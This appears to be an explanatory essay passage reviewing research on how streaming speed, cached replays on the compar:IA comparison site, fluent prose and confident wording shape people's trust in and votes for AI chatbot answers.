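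According to the paper's abstract, speed correlated with trustworthiness, but the three normal styles did not differ significantly on that question. The difference was between text that ran forwards and scrambled text, which one participant took for an error and which no ordinary chatbot displays. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that streaming speed changes trust, although it does suggest a small effect on judged quality.

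Participants' comments were more striking than their ratings. Some wrote that the slow tool gave more detail or that the fast one lacked depth, though the study had paired texts with speeds at random. One person liked the slow display because it gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which led them to assume the response was accurate. The study didn't measure reliance, since nobody had to use the text for anything. Participants were about equally willing to use the tool at all three forward speeds.

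In *Worth the Wait?*, Jin and Gong (2026) found that people accept a chatbot's response more readily when it appears word by word than when it appears line by line, because they feel more immersed in it. The advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content. The man with the painkiller needs to understand his answer, so the effect may be weaker for him than for someone reading a chatbot's joke.

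### Who sets the pace

The model and its hardware limit how fast text can appear, but below that limit the pace is up to the company running the chatbot. Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, propose slowing down passages that are hard to read and speeding up easy ones, which would free computing power for other users. For each kind of text, the operator picks the slowest pace that still keeps ahead of a chosen share of readers, such as 99 percent. With two kinds of text, A and B, the saving is

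saving = 1 − (p_A × s_A + p_B × s_B)/s_max

where p is the share of users reading each kind, s is the pace chosen for it, and s_max is the fastest the system can go. Suppose half the users are reading recipes and need 12 tokens a second, the other half are reading about monetary policy and need 8, and the system normally sends everyone 12. The saving is 1 − 10/12, or about 17 percent. (These figures are invented, but Xiao and Yang report savings of up to 16.8 percent for their own method.)

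They tested the method on 300 people and report that it did not harm the user experience. In their model, faster text never makes readers less comfortable. But Zhou and colleagues found that comfort ratings fell from 1.09 at 600 words a minute to 0.85 at 6,000. If operators adopted the method, a slow stream would often mean that a passage is hard to read, but it would not be evidence of whether the passage is right.

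An operator can also store answers in a cache and return them almost immediately, at almost no cost, when someone repeats a question. In 2026, caching on a French government website accidentally created by far the largest test of what happens when an answer appears all at once.

### A lottery between fresh and stored answers

On compar:IA, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for the one they prefer. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 votes between the site's launch in October 2024 and February 2026. About 89 percent of the data is in French, and schools and universities use the site widely. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) points out that the votes do not directly measure factual accuracy and are partly associated with presentation, such as bold text.

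The site's designers expected faster answers to have an advantage. Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng tested this in *Worth the Wait?*, using a cache that the site had introduced in March 2026 to save money. It worked like this:

1. When a model answered a visitor's opening prompt, the site stored the answer.
2. If another visitor sent the same prompt to the same model while the answer was still in store (it expired after 48 hours without use), the software drew a random number.
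3. Depending on the draw, the visitor got either a fresh answer, streamed as the model wrote it, or a replay of a stored one.

The developers meant replays to look like ordinary streaming. Their code split longer stored answers into about fifteen pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each. But the server read both answers together and cut the replay's pause short whenever the other model produced text. Half of all replays finished within 0.3 seconds, while the median fresh answer to the same set of prompts took 4.3 seconds. Visitors therefore saw one side of the screen fill almost at once while the other model was usually still writing.

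The site displayed nothing until both models had begun to answer, so when a replay appeared next to a fresh answer, the wait for the first word was the same for both. The replay's text then appeared faster, almost all at once.

Chen and colleagues found 11,699 answers from March to May 2026 that could have been replays, and 65 percent of them were. The site's operators seem to have raised the odds of a replay in early April, and the odds also differed between prompts and models, so the researchers compared answers to the same prompt and allowed for the week. Within the same model and prompt, replays and fresh answers went to similar visitors at similar times of day, and their texts differed in length by only about 1 percent, as expected from a random draw. The public records don't show which answers the site could have replayed, so the researchers inferred this from the logs. They left out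 about 6 percent of replays because they could find no earlier copy.

Replays won 22 percent of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replay and a fresh answer. The main analysis covers 1,005 decisive votes and compares answers to the same prompt. In that analysis, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 17 to 34.

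Counting only decisive votes leaves out ties, which makes the effect look larger. If a tie counts as half a win, the drop is 15.9 points. Most conversations also ended without a vote. For every 100 answers that could have been replays, replaying them led to about 1.5 fewer wins and about 2.3 more losses.

### The same words, streamed and replayed

A replay repeats something the model wrote for an earlier visitor, so the researchers could also compare how the same text did in both forms. Across the 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes in both, a text won on average 57 percent of its decisive votes when it unfolded and 29 percent when it appeared at once.

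This comparison rules out any difference in wording, but not every appearance of these texts was randomized, because the first had to be fresh, before the text was in the cache. A text might also have gone out of date, for example if the prompt asked for today's date, but that doesn't explain much of the loss, which was still 24.7 points in the main analysis after excluding prompts that depend on time or current events.

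Because the words were identical, the way they appeared on screen was no guide to the quality of the content. Voters who gave it any weight made a mistake if they were trying to judge the content, but not if they simply enjoyed watching text appear and voted for that. Votes alone can't show which they were doing.

Voters could add labels to explain their choice. Compared with fresh answers to the same prompt, replays were 21.0 points less likely to be labeled "complete", 12.7 points more likely to be labeled "superficial" and 8.0 points more likely to be labeled "incorrect". The differences were similar for identical texts, at 23.2, 12.2 and 7.0 points. Only about 6 percent of votes carried the label "incorrect", so a difference of 7 or 8 points is large.

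We can't conclude from the labels that people believed the same facts less when they appeared at once. The labels were optional, and people chose them while voting. Someone who already preferred the other answer may have looked for a reason and clicked "incorrect" without doubting any particular claim. Chen and colleagues accept that the labels show how people justified a choice and may not show what they believed.

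Part of the loss came from the contrast with a fresh answer on the same screen. Visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up, and they did so for 5.6 percent of answers when both sides were fresh. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay next to a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay. Replays therefore got fewer thumbs-up even when nothing else on the screen was unfolding, but the gap was about half as large.

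This matters for the painkiller question because most people use one chatbot at a time. The thumbs and the laboratory ratings both suggest that the penalty would be smaller there. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the fast style scored 0.14 points lower on quality than the medium style, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.83. If voters' impressions of two equally good answers varied by that much, lowering the rating of one by 0.14 points would reduce its chance of winning from 50 percent to about 45. The calculation is rough, since people who compare two texts directly may be more consistent than people who rate one at a time, but a drop of about 5 percentage points is much smaller than the loss on compar:IA.

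The prompts were also unusual. The site could replay an answer only if several people had typed the same prompt, so many of the prompts were short questions, such as one asking for the capital of France, or exercises that a teacher had probably set. The ten most common prompts account for 62 percent of the answers that could have been replays. The results may not carry over to long, personal questions, or to people who are neither French-speaking nor students. In October 2026, compar:IA's developers also merged a fix that lets each answer appear at its own pace, so its replays should now look more like the streaming they were meant to imitate.

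### When a stream is slow

The replays do not show whether a slow stream is better or worse than a quick one. Ordinary records can't easily show this either, because hard questions tend to produce long answers, which take more time. People who appear to prefer slow answers may just prefer long ones.

Chen and colleagues first compared each answer's response time with that of answers of similar length from the same model in the same month. Then they looked for delays that had nothing to do with the question. Suppose a model usually needs 20 seconds for an answer of a certain length, but one day its provider is overloaded and other visitors wait 25 seconds. Anyone who uses the site that day will probably wait longer too, whatever they ask. The researchers used other visitors' delays on the same day to predict each person's delay, then checked whether the predicted delay was related to votes.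 Economists call such an outside source of variation an instrument.

This works only if busy days don't bring different visitors or questions, and if congestion affects people only through the wait. The data support the first assumption fairly well, because prompts weren't longer on congested days and visitors weren't more experienced. The second is less certain, because models produced slightly less reasoning text on those days and an overloaded server may have slowed the rest of the page.

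The analysis covered 324,029 conversations in which both answers were fresh, with a median time of 20 seconds to the last word. Slower answers did not win more votes. The estimate based on congestion ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4 for a doubling of the time, so a large gain is unlikely, but a loss is harder to rule out. Slower answers lost votes in one version of the analysis, which did not account for which model was on the left, and they also got slightly more thumbs-down in general.

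This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that answers seemed more thoughtful when the first word came later. Congestion lengthened the total time to the last word, and an answer that seems thoughtful may still not win a vote. The travel site is a closer match, because people there gained nothing from watching the same search for longer.

Waiting did affect whether people continued. About 23 percent of compar:IA visitors asked a second question, and doubling the time of the first exchange lowered that chance by about 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Across the other four fifths, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, people were about equally likely to continue. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, they were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

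To see whether this happens outside a comparison site, Chen and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing their transcripts. They analyzed nearly 4.4 million replies from April 2023 to July 2025, comparing replies from different models within the same hour. Users sent another message after 39.2 percent of replies. When a reply took roughly 2.7 times as long as similar ones, the chance of another message was 1.3 percentage points lower, or 1.8 points lower when the researchers used only the delays that congestion predicted.

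Despite the size of the WildChat dataset, its result may not apply to users of newer systems. The congestion-based estimate was clearly negative for GPT-3.5 models, but for the GPT-4 generation and o1 it was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The number of follow-up questions is also a poor measure of trust, because people stop asking when they lose patience and when they have what they need. Some of the messages they didn't send might have asked for evidence or disputed the answer. If slow service discourages those messages in particular, it could increase overreliance without increasing trust in the system. The two datasets don't show whether this happens.

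### Effort or easier reading

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why an unfolding answer does better. People may take the moving text as a sign that the system is working on their question and value the answer more for that reason, as they did with the list of airlines. Or unfolding text may be easier to follow and hold attention better, while people may skim a block that appears at once or take it for a stock reply.

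The labels fit the effort explanation well, since people would call a rushed job "superficial" and not "complete". But Efendić and colleagues found that people who saw more effort in an algorithm's forecast did not think it more accurate. A forecast is a single prediction, though, and people may give effort more weight when they judge writing. Buell and Norton's explanation for the travel site also depends on gratitude toward a company, and it's not obvious that anyone feels grateful to an anonymous model.

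The speed experiment offers some support for the reading explanation. People rated the text highest at the pace they found most comfortable. The backwards text took as long to appear as the medium text and kept the screen just as busy, but its quality rating was 0.67 instead of 0.96. If visible activity were enough, the backwards text should have been rated as highly, though it may also have lost points for looking like a malfunction. Zhou and colleagues cite an older study of computer terminals by Tombaugh and colleagues, in which people understood text better at 30 characters a second than at 15 or 960.

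However, a replayed answer stays on the screen, so people can read it at their own pace. If ease of reading were the whole explanation, very short answers should lose little from appearing at once. On compar:IA, the estimated loss was 19 points for answers averaging under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500. This difference gives the reading explanation only weak support, because the margin of error for short answers is wide enough to include zero, and a direct test of whether the loss grew with length found no clear trend.

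The two explanations have different implications for people who can't check an answer. If unfolding text helps people understand an answer, it might also help them notice a contradiction or a missing step, which would make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it only makes the system seem hardworking, people should accept more answers, both right and wrong.

The researchers propose an experiment to test whether unfolding text has an advantage because people infer effort from it or because it is easier to follow. People would see the same answer over the same length of time, either unfolding at a readable pace or appearing mostly in a final burst. Half of them would learn beforehand that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model does. If people had been inferring effort, knowing this should shrink the advantage without making the text less comfortable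 to read. If the advantage comes only from easier reading, knowing this should make no difference.

Before giving any overall opinion, participants would also estimate how likely a specific claim in the answer is to be correct. The researchers would know in advance which claims were correct. These estimates would measure belief directly, which neither the votes nor the optional labels can do.

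## Why easily read text seems true

If unfolding text does well partly because it is easier to read, ease of reading may also matter once the whole answer is on the screen. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement when it is easy to take in. Some researchers now worry that this makes AI answers too believable, because language models write smoothly whether they are right or wrong.

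Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive, read or understand something. Some researchers use the term for the speed and accuracy of the mental process itself, as in *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002), but a person can read quickly without noticing that it was easy. Fluency comes in several kinds:

- Perceptual fluency is the ease of making out what is physically there. It depends on features such as the contrast between text and background. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, also list legible handwriting, readable fonts, clear audio and a familiar accent.
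- Linguistic fluency depends on the wording. Common words and simple sentences are easier to read.
- Conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping the meaning, for example when a sentence follows naturally from the one before.

Repetition can make text easier to read and understand, because people recognize both the words and the meaning faster the second time. The interface largely determines how legible an AI answer is, and the model determines its wording.

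Fluency often goes together with clarity, familiarity and expressed confidence, but it differs from each of them. "Take care with this if your blood pressure worries you" is easy to read but unclear, because a man deciding whether to take a painkiller can't learn from it whether he can. He might find the exact answer in a dosing table whose small print is hard to read. A familiar proverb is hard to read in pale grey type, and a surprising fact is easy to read in large black type. "This might be safe, but I'm not sure" is fluent and expresses little confidence. "Concomitant administration is categorically contraindicated" expresses a lot of confidence, but he may have to read it three times.

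### Repeated statements and legible ones

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people to rate how sure they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true. The statements covered subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and few college students were likely to know whether they were right. Participants returned twice, at two-week intervals, and rated some of the same statements again along with new ones. Ratings rose for the repeated statements and stayed the same for the others. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

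The ratings rose for both true and false statements. People seem to have become more willing to accept statements in general, which signal detection theory calls a change in c, and there is no sign that they became better at telling true from false.

Other researchers have since found the effect in advertising, political opinions, rumors and health claims, according to Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025). Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised the truth ratings even of statements that contradicted what participants knew.

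In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies of how repetition affects the perceived truth of statements. On average, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.49 standard deviations (d = 0.49). If ratings follow a normal curve, the average repeated statement would be rated truer than about 69 percent of new ones. The effect was smaller when the researchers compared ratings of the same statements the first and second time people encountered them.

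Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but people may also remember having seen it and assume that it came from a good source. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, removed this possibility by changing only how visible the statements were. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stood out, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance would predict, and the less visible ones about as often as chance.

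This is good evidence that ease alone can affect belief, but the effect was small (about d = 0.13). The average easy statement would score higher than only about 55 percent of the harder ones.

These experiments varied color and repetition in isolated statements. An AI answer is usually a few paragraphs long, and its fluency comes mostly from the writing. Wänke and Hansen (2015) also point out in *Relative Processing Fluency* that people tend to like things more when they find them easy to perceive. Someone who prefers the smoother of two answers therefore doesn't necessarily think it is more likely to be right.

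### Why ease might be a sign of truth

The psychologist Christian Unkelbach argues that people have learned to connect fluency with truth because the two usually go together. For example, people who are wrong about where the city of Osorno is will name different countries, while those who are right will all name Chile. The true statement therefore tends to be the one we encounter most often, which makes it the easiest to read.

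Whether fluency deserves any weight depends on how much more common it is among true statements than among false ones:

odds of truth, given fluency = odds of truth beforehand × P(fluent | true)/P(fluent | false)

Suppose, in an invented example, that true and false statements are equally common, and that 60 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones are easy to read. An easily read statement is then twice as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of about 67 percent. A reader who gives fluency this much weight is using a valid cue well.

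If people learned to associate easy reading with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach (2007) tested this by giving participants practice statements in which the easily read ones were usually false. Afterwards, they rated easily read statements as less likely to be true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found that this lesson was harder to learn when the ease came from repetition than from color contrast, and that people who learned it from color contrast did not apply it to repeated statements. Chatbot users who have learned to distrust polished prose might therefore still be swayed by a claim the chatbot repeats.

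People can also discount fluency when they notice that it comes from something unrelated to truth, such as large print. But awareness may not fully correct for fluency's influence. In 2017 Nadarevic and Aßfalg explained the illusory truth effect to participants and asked them to avoid it, which made the effect smaller but did not remove it.

Dechêne and colleagues found in 2009 that repetition has a larger effect when people judge a mixture of repeated and new statements than when they have seen all the statements before. The ease of reading a statement seems to matter mostly when others are harder to read. People may therefore notice a chatbot's smoothness more when they compare its answer with a clumsy forum post than when they read one smooth chatbot answer after another.

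### Whether difficult text makes people think

Text that is hard to read might make people think more carefully. In 2007 Alter and colleagues gave 40 students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the puzzles in a small grey font solved 2.45 of the three on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a clear font. Alter and colleagues concluded that difficulty in reading had prompted more careful reasoning.

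The result did not hold up in 2015, when Meyer and colleagues combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment. They found that the font made no difference to how many puzzles people solved. Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly, but people showed little sign of using the extra time to reason. Designers therefore have little reason to expect people to read an AI answer more carefully because its font is hard to read.

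People can find a statement more believable when it is easy to read, even if hard-to-read print doesn't make them reason better, so this failure doesn't count against the illusory truth effect.

### The argument from cheap fluency

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, combine the psychology of fluency with an argument from economics and call the result the "Fluency Trap". Step by step, the argument is:

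1. Readers treat fluent text as more likely to be true.
2. Fluent prose used to take effort or knowledge, so it was a reasonable sign of a competent author.
3. Language models have made fluent prose nearly free, so it no longer is.
4. Readers have not adjusted.
5. Readers therefore trust AI text more than they should.

In the invented example, fluency was evidence of truth because 60 percent of true statements and only 30 percent of false ones read easily. If a model makes 95 percent of both read easily, the ratio falls from 2:1 to 1:1, and an easily read statement is no more likely to be true than any other. A reader who still treats fluency as evidence will be 67 percent sure of statements that are true half the time.

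The experiments on color and repetition support the claim that readers give fluency some weight, although legibility had only a small effect and neither tested good prose. The other steps need evidence about how much effort writing used to take, what AI has changed and how readers have reacted.

### What good writing used to show

The economics comes from Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling. A signal can separate able people from less able ones if it is worth sending only for the able:

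cost to the able < benefit < cost to the less able

Suppose a carefully written job application raises a programmer's expected earnings by $50 (another invented figure). If writing it takes $20 worth of a good programmer's time and $70 worth of a weak one's, only the good one will write it, so employers can use it to tell the two apart. If software writes it for both at no cost, both will send it and employers can no longer use it that way.

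Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on coding jobs at Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value a close fit, because it was associated with more effort, and effort correlated with completing the job successfully.

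After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for a well-fitted proposal fell sharply, and a proposal's fit no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals that workers wrote with the site's own AI tool, the better-fitted ones had taken less effort. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where proposals carried no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

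The evidence fits the claim that AI has made a once informative kind of writing much less informative. But Galdin and Silbert measured how well a proposal was tailored to a job, not how easily it read. A proposal can be clumsily written and still answer every point in the advertisement.

### Readers who adjusted

Evidence from the same site suggests that readers do not go on trusting as before. On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter with one click. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analyzed about 5.8 million applications from the months before and after, using shared keywords to measure how well each letter matched the job. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from the tool, so differences between applicants narrowed.

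Although employers could not see who had used the tool, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback (a private conversation with the employer) fell by 52 percent. The drop appeared within the first month and also affected letters written without the tool. It was larger among employers who had recently hired someone for similar work. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score on the site rose by 22 percent. Employers seem to have relied less on tailored letters once these became easy to fake, and more on reputation scores, which were harder to fake.

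Chatbot users may find this harder. Employers on the site received about 50 applications per job and could see that many letters suddenly looked alike. They also had money at stake and found out whether the work was good. The man with the painkiller sees one answer, and if he takes the tablet and feels fine, he still doesn't know whether the advice was right. He gets little of the feedback from which Unkelbach's participants learned to reverse the cue.

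### Whether AI text is easier to read

The argument also assumes that AI text is fluent enough to seem more true as a result. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite news articles without changing the facts, producing 496 pairs of original and rewritten articles. They then estimated reading times with a model trained on recordings of people's eye movements.

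| Average per article | Human original | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |
| Number of words | 511 | 496 |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |

The AI versions used longer and rarer words, which slow readers down, but each word was easier to predict from the words before it, which speeds them up. Overall, the predicted reading time was about 1.5 percent, or 3.5 milliseconds, longer per word. That difference is much smaller than the prediction model's typical error for a single text, about 15 milliseconds per word. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but the model was trained on newspaper articles, encyclopedia-style passages and an Agatha Christie novel, so it could consistently overestimate or underestimate reading times for AI prose.

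News articles are also a demanding comparison, since journalists write them to be read quickly. An AI model's text may be no easier to read than a news report but still far smoother than what most people can write. That would be enough to support the argument that AI makes fluent text easy to produce.

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) timed 606 people as they read short texts on four subjects, such as malware and the US Senate. Each person read two openings of Wikipedia articles and two texts of about the same length from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. People spent about 5 percent less time per word on the AI texts and rated them clearer and more engaging. They made no more mistakes on comprehension questions.

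The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models were three years apart and the human texts were of different kinds. Together they suggest that AI text is at most slightly easier to read than competent human writing.

### Whether readers trust it more

Huschens and colleagues also asked how competent and trustworthy the texts seemed. They found no significant difference on either scale, though the clearer AI texts should have scored higher if ease of reading strongly affected trust. However, all the texts averaged above 4 out of 5, which left little room for higher scores. The researchers had also found no major errors in the AI versions, so the experiment couldn't test whether fluency would have kept people from noticing one.

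Zhang, Huang and colleagues showed 81 people three short summaries each, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some summaries were true, and the researchers had fabricated others in the same scholarly style, with details such as a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty". Participants rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries carried a "Made with AI" banner, and others appeared with an evidence display (discussed later with other interfaces).

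| Summary | Topics | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, no label | Silk, matcha | 6.28 |
| True, no label | Quantum computing | 5.78 |
| Fabricated, with label | Quantum computing | 5.04 |
| True, with label | Silk, matcha | 6.70 |

When the text had no label, people rated the fabrications about as highly as the true text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation of the Fluency Trap, and some participants said they had relied on the writing, including one who judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

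But all the summaries were fluent. People without expert knowledge couldn't spot these fabrications, and they might have failed just as badly if the text had been awkward. The unlabeled fabrications were also about different topics from the unlabeled true text. Both averages for quantum computing are lower than both averages for silk and matcha, so people may have found quantum computing harder to believe. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully separate topic from truth and labeling.

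*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) provides a stronger sign that AI wording can raise trust. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent texts through a chain of 100 AI agents, each of which passed on the important parts of the message it received. The original texts included very hedged and very assertive ones about artificial sweeteners and weight. Participants then read either the originals or the versions that came out of the chain.

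| Average rating (1 to 7) | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged text: credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Hedged text: would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| Assertive text: credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Assertive text: would use sweeteners | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Ratings of credibility and trust rose for both texts, but people's stated willingness to use sweeteners did not rise for either.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from fluency. The chain changed the wording and also moved both texts toward moderate confidence, which can affect trust separately. The originals were also strange. One extreme version presented its claims as "biological certainty", and almost any rewrite would have sounded more sensible.

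In another part of the research, a 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words as it passed through the chain. People who read the short version answered 42 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81 percent for the original. They also rated it as less informative, so the smooth AI text did not stop them noticing that something was missing. Ghafouri and Ferrara say that AI relaying makes text more credible while removing substance. However, they measured credibility on the sweetener texts and recall on the news article, so they did not show both effects in the same text.

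In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) use the term "fluency illusion" for polished AI advice about diabetes that sounds more authoritative than its medical content justifies. They interviewed 21 patients and had seven physicians rate answers from four AI systems. The systems did well on factual explanations and worse on reasoning about medication, which is what the man with the painkiller needs. Smooth prose could keep him from noticing that difference, but the researchers did not test whether it made patients believe the weaker answers.

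Unlike Hasher and colleagues and Reber and Schwarz, these researchers did not change fluency alone. They compared AI text with human text, true text with false text, or original text with rewritten text. Zhou and colleagues came closer with their scrambled text, but participants may have thought the tool was broken. The evidence that polish has become a poorer guide to competence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes people overtrust AI answers.

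### What happens when readers know it is AI

Some evidence even suggests that people trust AI too little. Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that people rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated. The labels lowered ratings even for true headlines and headlines written by people. In the table of summaries, the true text with a label scored highest, but that comparison is unreliable because the topics differed. In an experiment with health content, labels had no significant effect overall.

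Readers may believe AI-labeled text less because they discount its fluency once they know how it was produced, or they may just dislike or distrust AI. Either way, a label that lowers belief in true and false headlines alike makes people more skeptical without helping them tell which headlines are true.

Chatbot users know they are reading AI text and, unlike people who come across a labeled headline, have usually asked for it. Huschens and colleagues showed one group of participants texts in a copy of the ChatGPT interface and another group the same texts on a copy of a Wikipedia page. The two groups found the texts equally credible.

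## Confident wording, length and citations

Smooth prose is at most an indirect sign of a good answer, since it makes no claim about accuracy. Confident wording is a more direct sign because it indicates how much the reader is meant to rely on the answer. For example, a chatbot might tell a man asking about a painkiller "this is definitely safe" or "I'm not sure, but this is probably safe".

Whether he should go along with that depends on how expressed confidence, meaning the certainty that the wording conveys, relates to model confidence and to accuracy. Any two of these three can agree while the other one differs, as with these invented chatbots:

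| Invented data | Confidence the wording conveys | Model confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Chatbot B | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Chatbot C | 60% | 95% | 60% |

Chatbot A has the information its readers need, but its wording obscures it, so rewording the answers would solve the problem. Chatbot B's wording accurately reflects the model's confidence but still misleads people, so solving the problem would require a better model. Chatbot C's readers get the right impression by luck, perhaps because its developer trained it to hedge everything. If the developer raised its accuracy to 95 percent and kept the hedges, readers would trust it too little.

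### Confidence between people

People tend to take each other's confidence as a sign of knowledge, which Price and Stone (2004) call the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, they asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors who had estimated how likely several stocks were to rise. One advisor's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the extreme advisor. An advisor's confidence also influenced how knowledgeable students thought the advisor was and how often they thought the advisor had been right.

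However, confident speakers can lose more credibility when they make a mistake. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes an experiment in which people judged two witnesses to a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) explains that people use an error to judge how well a witness's confidence matches the facts.

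An invented example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose half of all witnesses are careful and the other half are bluffers. When they sound sure, careful witnesses are right 95 percent of the time and bluffers only 60 percent, so a confident statement from an unknown witness is right about 78 percent of the time. Bluffers make confident errors eight times as often as careful witnesses (40 percent against 5), so a witness who makes one is 89 percent likely to be a bluffer. The chance that this witness's next confident statement is right falls to 64 percent. A mistake by someone who only said "I think so" is much weaker evidence of bluffing, because careful witnesses make those mistakes too.

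This correction works only if people find out about the error. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested what happens when they don't. In the second of its two experiments, 377 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of strangers from photographs and could revise each guess after hearing from an advisor. Some advisors were 85 to 100 percent confident and others 25 to 35 percent. Half of the advisors were always right and half were always wrong. Some participants learned after each photograph whether the advisor had been right, and others never did.

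| Advisor's credibility (1 to 5) | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Right or wrong, no feedback | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Without feedback, people preferred confident advisors, right or wrong. They also moved their own guesses 93 percent of the way toward a confident advisor's estimate, compared with 60 percent for an unsure one. When people got feedback, they gave the lowest ratings to confident advisors who were wrong.

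Another group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. Of those with a confident advisor, 35 percent bought feedback at least once, compared with 53 percent of those with an unsure one. The advisor's confidence therefore made people less likely to get the feedback that could have shown it was unwarranted.

A programmer can often test a chatbot's code by running it. The man with the painkiller gets hardly any feedback, and finding a pharmacist late at night takes time. If he treats chatbots as these students treated their advisors, a confident answer will persuade him more and make him less likely to check it. Real conversations offer only weak evidence on this. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned and disputed answers more when the answers expressed uncertainty, but several other features, such as mentions of outside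 sources, were also associated with more scrutiny.

Greater confidence doesn't always make an advisor seem more expert. Palmeira and Heath (2025) report in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself is very certain. Exposed overconfidence doesn't always carry a penalty either. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2018) compared verbal and nonverbal expressions of confidence. Job candidates who conveyed confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted choice even after people learned that they were overconfident, as Meikle explains in Mendoza College of Business' *Research* (2018). One possible reason is that a confident manner makes no specific claim for an error to disprove. An AI voice that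 sounds assured might benefit in the same way, but these experiments were about people.

### What readers take from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 Americans and had each of them judge a model's answers to 40 questions, using only the text of the answers. Some questions were multiple-choice, from high-school to professional level, and others were trivia. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models wrote by default.

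The table below also includes results from a second experiment for explanations worded to match the model's confidence. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and the share of correct answers, so lower is better. AUROC measures discrimination, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
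| Calibration error: readers, default wording | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination: model confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: readers, default wording | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and readers were much more confident in the answers than the models' accuracy justified. A small version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions, and readers' calibration error there was only slightly larger than the model's. Yet the trivia readers were no better than the multiple-choice readers at telling right answers from wrong ones.

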